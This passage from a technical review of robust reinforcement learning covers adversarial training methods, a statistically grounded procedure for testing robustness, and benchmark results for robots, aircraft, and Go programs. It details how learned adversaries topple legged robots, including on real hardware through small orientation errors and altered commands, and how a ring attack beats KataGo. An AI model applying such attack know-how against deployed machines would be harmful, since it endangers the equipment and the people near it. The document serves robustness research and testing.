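where r is the robot's reward and danger(s) rises when, for example, its torso drops too low. The adversary thus loses reward when the robot is close to falling, and learns to hold back there. This protects training from a flood of hopeless situations. It does not make the policy averse to bad luck.

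The other part of RACER is a penalty on disagreement between the two value networks, or critics, that its underlying algorithm trains. The algorithm uses the lower of their estimates to avoid optimism, but under attack the critics can disagree widely, which makes the lower estimate far too pessimistic. The penalty is based on their squared difference, divided by the average size of the values. Against adversaries newly trained on the finished policies, RACER scored 300 on a walking task, compared with 254 for QARL, the method it builds on, which makes the adversary gradually more rational. On the hopper, RACER scored 190 compared with QARL's 145, but with a standard deviation of 191 over five seeds.

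Removing either part lowered performance. The danger term mainly sped up early learning, and the penalty on disagreement made training steadier. A separate test of the penalty's weight gave less convincing evidence for it. Weights of 0.01 and 0.0001 improved the average score on all four tasks, but the intermediate weight of 0.001 lowered it on all four. The test used only five seeds and the spreads were large, so this pattern may be mostly noise.

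Both parts of RACER make adversarial training less harsh. An earlier paper from the same group tests more directly whether an agent facing an adversary needs extra pessimism. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, trained five critics and estimated each action's value as

mean of the critics + weight × their standard deviation

The weight fell from 1 to about 0.2 during training, so the agent initially favoured actions about which the critics disagreed. Wu and colleagues compared this with three pessimistic versions. Two subtracted the standard deviation, one with a falling weight and the other with a rising weight, and the third used the lowest of the five estimates. The optimistic version did best on all four tasks. They argue that the adversary already makes good actions look worse, so further pessimism stops the agent from trying them. But optimism also encourages exploration, so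 the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from avoiding the extra pessimism.

On the walking task, UACER scored 342 against a newly trained adversary, compared with 300 for RACER. The RACER paper does not test UACER, but the two papers report identical scores for the older methods on this task, so the figures appear comparable. On the half-cheetah task, the two methods scored almost the same, at 313 and 310.

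## Testing whether a policy is robust

Most results so far come from the people who proposed each method, and they chose the robots and disturbances used in their tests. A designer who has to approve a particular policy needs tests that a fragile policy is unlikely to pass.

### What random tests can show

Suppose a policy completes 300 runs under random disturbances without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which is 5% at p ≈ 0.01. The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. After n runs without a failure, this upper limit is about 3/n, so lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such runs.

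The limit also applies only to disturbances drawn in the same way as in the test. Suppose a robot falls only after one particular sequence of 20 pushes, each from the left or the right. If each run has 20 pushes, and each push is equally likely to come from either side, that sequence occurs about once in a million runs, so 300 random runs will almost certainly miss it. An adversary searches for such sequences, and once it has learned this one, it can cause a fall on every run.

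In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a simple policy that made a simulated four-legged robot, the ANYmal, walk forward over flat ground at 0.4 m/s. Four standard tests applied random pushes of up to 100 N along each horizontal axis: one constant push, pushes that changed every two seconds, pushes of maximum strength in random directions, and a single impact lasting 0.2 seconds. None caused a fall in 1,000 trials, which puts the failure rate below about 0.3%. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning, with the same limit on its force, made the robot fall every time.

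Human testers rarely found the weakness either. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the robot by joystick. They could push the robot and override its sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded, and the quickest of them needed 4.0 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for an adversary with similarly limited information and reaction speed.

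The adversary's 100% success rate shows that a damaging sequence of disturbances exists within the limits, but it does not predict how often the robot will fall in use. Random tests give a better estimate of the failure rate if nobody is trying to topple the robot and the random pushes resemble real ones. That estimate can be far too low if an opponent may study the policy, or if nobody knows how real disturbances are distributed.

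### A test procedure

The policy should stay frozen throughout these tests. If the designer adjusts it after a failure, the failed test becomes part of its training, and the adjusted policy has to be tested under new conditions for the result to be fair.

1. **Nominal conditions.** Run the policy without disturbances, next to a policy trained for equally long by the same learning algorithm without the robust method. The difference is the price of robustness. Check safety limits separately, because a high return can hide damage to the machine.

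2. **Low percentiles.** Report the low end of the results as well as the mean. The spread of returns over many runs of one policy shows how often that policy does badly, while the spread between policies from different random seeds shows how reliable the training method is. Five seeds are too few for the second purpose. The worst of five has only a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of belonging to the bottom tenth of all possible seeds, and it takes 29 seeds to raise that chance to 95%.

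3. **Physical parameters that training never varied.** Change quantities such as mass, friction, motor strength and delay, first separately and then together, until the policy fails. Measurements from the real machine can set the scale. For a two-armed robot, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, took an execution delay of 83 milliseconds and a command error of 0.02 radians from hardware logs. They made these the second of four test levels, so the test also covered worse conditions than the logs contained.

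4. **A new adversary.** Train adversaries from scratch against the frozen policy, using several seeds, because a policy that resists its own training adversary may still lose to others. Reward them for the failure that matters. In Shi and colleagues' tests, an adversary that simply received the negative of the robot's reward never toppled it. A fall ended the run with a reward of zero, so making the robot walk badly paid better. Then reduce the adversary's budget until its attacks stop working. The smallest budget that still causes a failure is a useful measure for comparing policies.

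5. **Other kinds of disturbance.** If training used pushes, test false sensor readings, altered commands and changes to the scene, and then combine them. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, offer more than 60 tasks for this purpose, with disturbances that can act at every step or only now and then. Some of their tests apply the same disturbance in training and testing, and others only in testing. Standard PPO deteriorated faster in the second case when they added noise to the half-cheetah's readings and actions, and this is the case that matters for unforeseen conditions.

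6. **Real hardware.** Repeat the most damaging cases on the machine, with a safety stop. An attack may exploit an error in the simulator, in which case the simulator needs correcting. Not every attack is repeatable: Shi and colleagues could feed false readings and commands to a real robot, but they could not reproduce the simulated forces accurately.

### Comparing the methods on equal terms

Gu and colleagues compared only a few robust methods with one another. In two robot-arm tasks, they changed features of the scene together, such as the distance to a door and the height of its handle. RSC, which rewrites recorded experience to break misleading links between such features, did best of three methods. It beat ATLA, the alternating method in which an adversary falsifies observations. Gu and colleagues also had a language model choose false readings for a four-legged robot. These did more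 damage than random readings from the same range, which again shows that random noise is a weak test of robustness.

In RobustRLlib, from October 2026, Chen and colleagues tested 17 robust methods and six standard ones under 273 disturbance settings, mostly with five seeds and 20 runs per setting. Their largest comparison covered 14 of the robust methods and changed quantities such as gravity, body shape and motor strength. A score of 0 corresponds roughly to a random policy and 100 to an expert or well-trained one. Under the mildest changes, about 10% on the walking robots, the robust methods led the standard ones by 10.3 points on average. Under the most severe, about 40%, the lead shrank to 5.1 points, and both groups scored much lower.

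Some of that lead came from stronger underlying algorithms. One group of methods for fixed data sets, which generate imagined future transitions, scored 9.8 points above the average standard method but only 2.5 above the algorithm they all extend. Methods that learn by interacting with a simulator gained more from their robust components. Those that changed the learning rule gained 5.5 points over their base algorithms (95% interval 2.8 to 8.3), and those that changed the training environment gained 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6). These intervals overlap too much to rank the two groups.

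Chen and colleagues also tested the hopper under single kinds of disturbance. Among the methods that learn by interaction, these did best:

| Disturbance in the test | Best method | Did its training include this kind? |
|---|---|---|
| Altered dynamics, such as weaker motors or pushes | Random physical parameters | Partly |
| Delayed actions | Random physical parameters | No |
| False observations | Observation adversary with a smoothness penalty | Yes |
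| Altered actions | Observation adversary with a smoothness penalty | No |

In the second and fourth rows, training also protected the policy against a kind of disturbance it had not included. But the table ranks complete training methods, so it cannot show which part of each method was responsible. The observation-adversary policy also had a memory of 100 steps and was trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO. The random-parameter method used SAC, which already includes the entropy bonus that Eysenbach and Levine found to improve robustness.

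Combined disturbances were harder to handle. Chen and colleagues applied several disturbances at once, with ranges taken from two earlier robotics projects, to the strongest method trained by interaction and the strongest trained on fixed data. Both scored less than half of what they had without disturbances. For the hopper, a delay of one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds) reduced the score by about two thirds. For an arm pushing an object, moving the goal by 25 centimetres reduced it by about a quarter.

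A policy can have a high success rate or return and still be unsafe, so safety needs to be measured separately. Two policies for opening a drawer with a robot arm both succeeded about 99.6% of the time under altered conditions. The one trained only on random parameters exceeded the limit on joint strain in every run. The other was trained with SPiDR, which adds a penalty where differently randomised simulators predict different next states, and it stayed within the limit in 84% of runs. On a humanoid robot, the two policies with the highest returns remained standing in only about a quarter of runs with delayed actions.

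These benchmarks do not fully compare the three approaches. Chen and colleagues included several adversarial methods and one that uses a robust MDP's worst-case backup when learning from fixed data, but none that uses exponential utility or the CVaR of the whole return. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) partly fills this gap by introducing and testing a risk-sensitive method. Under altered physics, the method did better in most environments than training on random parameters, training on the worst parameters, and PPO with a CVaR constraint. It also had the best mean return on four of five tasks, so its robustness did not come with worse ordinary performance. However, the method's developers ran the comparison themselves, as is usual for new methods.

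### Where protection carried over

Pinto and colleagues' idea that pushes can stand in for a wrong model has some experimental support. It helped with wrong masses in Lee and Lee's pendulum tests, and *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* describes similar benefits for altered friction. But when the test is the worst combination of physical parameters, RARL has done badly. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) gives these worst-case scores, averaged over ten seeds, with standard errors. The units differ between robots, so only scores in the same row are comparable:

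| Robot and number of uncertain parameters | Worst parameters (M2TD3) | RARL | Random parameters | Sequence of fixed worst models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 | 4.13 ± 0.11 | −1.77 ± 0.09 | 1.64 ± 0.13 | 0.90 ± 1.13 |
| Ant, 3 | 0.10 ± 0.10 | −2.38 ± 0.07 | −0.32 ± 0.03 | −0.52 ± 0.74 |
| Half-cheetah, 2 | 2.61 ± 0.16 | −0.70 ± 0.05 | 2.12 ± 0.13 | 1.81 ± 0.87 |
| Half-cheetah, 3 | 0.93 ± 0.21 | −0.81 ± 0.07 | 1.09 ± 0.06 | 0.25 ± 0.23 |
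| Hopper, 2 | 5.33 ± 0.28 | 3.34 ± 0.89 | 4.68 ± 0.15 | 32.68 ± 0.54 |

M2TD3 trains the policy against the worst parameters it can find in a given range, so this test matches its training. The last column shows the paper's own method, which treats a robust MDP as a series of ordinary problems, each with a fixed kernel. It was far ahead on the hopper but behind M2TD3 on the other robots, and results varied widely between seeds.

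RARL came last in every row, which may be partly because this version used DDPG, an older algorithm than the TD3 used by M2TD3 and the random-parameter method. In another benchmark, *RRLS* (2024), RARL did better than random parameters on some robots and worse on others, and the results varied too much for a firm ranking. M2TD3 beat ordinary TD3 in that benchmark, both in the worst case and on average.

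Training with some disturbances can also protect language models that use software tools against others. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters was trained with several kinds of disturbance, but never with tools that failed while running. The training still recovered 8.4 percentage points, or about 27%, of the performance lost to such failures. A proposed explanation is that the model had learned to keep retrying. The same training made no difference when the disturbance was a decoy tool with the same name as the right one, where retrying would not help.

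A policy that withstands a large disturbance of one kind may still fail under a small disturbance of another. Chen and colleagues tested a large vision-based model on the task of putting a battery into a computer mouse. The strongest blur altered the camera images by only 13% but reduced performance to a third of its normal level. Changing the brightness altered the images seven times as much but barely affected performance.

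### The fixed-wing aircraft

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (October 2025) compares adversarial and random training in a detailed simulation of a 4.9-kilogram aircraft that has to follow a looping path in wind. In adversarial training, a second player changes the six coefficients that determine the air's forces and turning effects on the aircraft. The limits on the size and speed of these changes come from flight data. In random training, the coefficients change randomly within the same limits.

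The researchers trained four policies per condition and tested each on 1,000 flights. The test adversary had trained against a separate, conventional controller, so neither group had met it before. These are the averages:

| Training | Rounds | Mean distance from path (m) | Largest distance in a flight (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 100 | 4.76 | 8.50 |
| Random changes | 500 | 4.94 | 8.81 |
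| Adversary | 100 | 5.83 | 10.85 |
| Adversary | 500 | 4.21 | 6.46 |

After 100 rounds, the adversarial policies performed worst, probably because they had not finished learning. After 500, they performed best. Their mean error was 15% lower, and their largest error 27% lower, than those of the policies trained on random changes. The difference in largest error is more convincing, because each of the four adversarial policies had a smaller average largest error than any of the eight trained on random changes, while the mean errors of the two groups overlap slightly. Policies in the best group rarely strayed by more than 15 metres, while those in the other three groups occasionally strayed by up to 25.

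A single policy trained for 1,000 rounds also beat a conventional controller. Its mean error was 2.29 metres under random changes, compared with 4.98 for the controller, and 2.77 metres under adversarial changes, compared with 5.96.

The test adversary was new, but it altered the same six coefficients as the training adversary, so the study does not show that the policies withstand other kinds of disturbance. An adversary trained against each frozen policy would have been a harder test. The study compares the two kinds of training only with an adversary present, so it does not show how much performance robust training gives up when there is none. The aircraft has not yet flown with any of these policies.

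### Walking robots

Shi and colleagues then attacked a much stronger controller, which a winning team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in caves and tunnels. Their adversary could alter the commanded speed by up to 0.5 m/s, add an error of up to 3 degrees to the robot's orientation readings and apply up to 15 N to its feet. It could change each of these only gradually. No single kind of attack toppled the robot, but any two together did, so testing each kind separately would have missed the weakness.

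The attack on commands and orientation also worked on the real robot. In both the simulator and the laboratory, the robot stayed upright when the orientation error was at most 2 degrees and lost its balance at 3. Errors of this size are realistic, since the robot's orientation estimate was sometimes off by almost 3 degrees even on a flat indoor floor. However, a natural error would rarely follow the most damaging pattern.

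They then continued training the controller, with a 5% chance of meeting the adversary in place of random disturbances. Newly trained adversaries could no longer topple it in the simulator or on the real robot, even with orientation errors of 5 degrees. On four kinds of terrain, the retraining changed the average error in following speed commands by less than 0.01 m/s. The retrained robot also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original quickly lost it. These were demonstrations, not counted trials, but they suggest that the protection extended to new surfaces.

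The simpler policy from the random-push tests did not do as well. Shi and colleagues first let the adversary push sideways in only one direction, and retrained the policy against those pushes. A new adversary that could push both ways toppled the robot again, mostly by pushing in the direction left out of training. Random pushes during training helped a similar policy withstand larger forces, but a learned adversary could still topple the robot. The most robust version was trained with random pushes first and then against an adversary.

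An adversary can also expose weaknesses through the timing of its disturbances. *Keep on Going* (2025), a study of humanoid robots, argues that an adversary that disturbs every time step wastes much of its effort while the robot is stable. The study therefore limits the adversary to a few time steps, which forces it to find the moments when the robot is most vulnerable.

### Superhuman Go programs

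The board game Go should be an easier case. The rules are known exactly, so the simulator is accurate, and an opponent can only make legal moves. The best programs play far better than any human. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and a larger search makes it stronger.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a trained adversary that reliably beats the Go program KataGo but loses to human amateurs. The adversary leads KataGo to build a ring of stones, then captures the ring because KataGo does not detect the danger. The attack can succeed even when KataGo searches up to 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned to play the attack without computer help and beat several superhuman programs with it.

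Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already added positions from the ring attack to its training. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which a program and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other, and they built a program on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

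| Defence | Search size per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 version) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against a new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, against the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, the new adversary won 81% of games when the program used a small search, but only 4% when it searched 4,096 positions. The program also won most of its games against every earlier adversary in the series. But the new adversary used less than 5% of the computation that went into the defended program. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which people find easy to recognise, so the program had apparently learned to counter particular versions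 but not the general pattern. The 91% in the table came from a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason.

The series also shows how a weak attack can make a policy look robust. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly against the programs they had trained to beat. The ninth beat those programs, even when the programs used large searches. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck during training. Similarly, a better adversary might still topple the walking robot that withstood every new attack.

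Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work, because defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation. The obstacle is finding enough attacks. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. In the conference version of their paper, they again report that no defence withstood adversaries that adapted to it. As of December 2026, no published Go program appears to withstand such adversaries.
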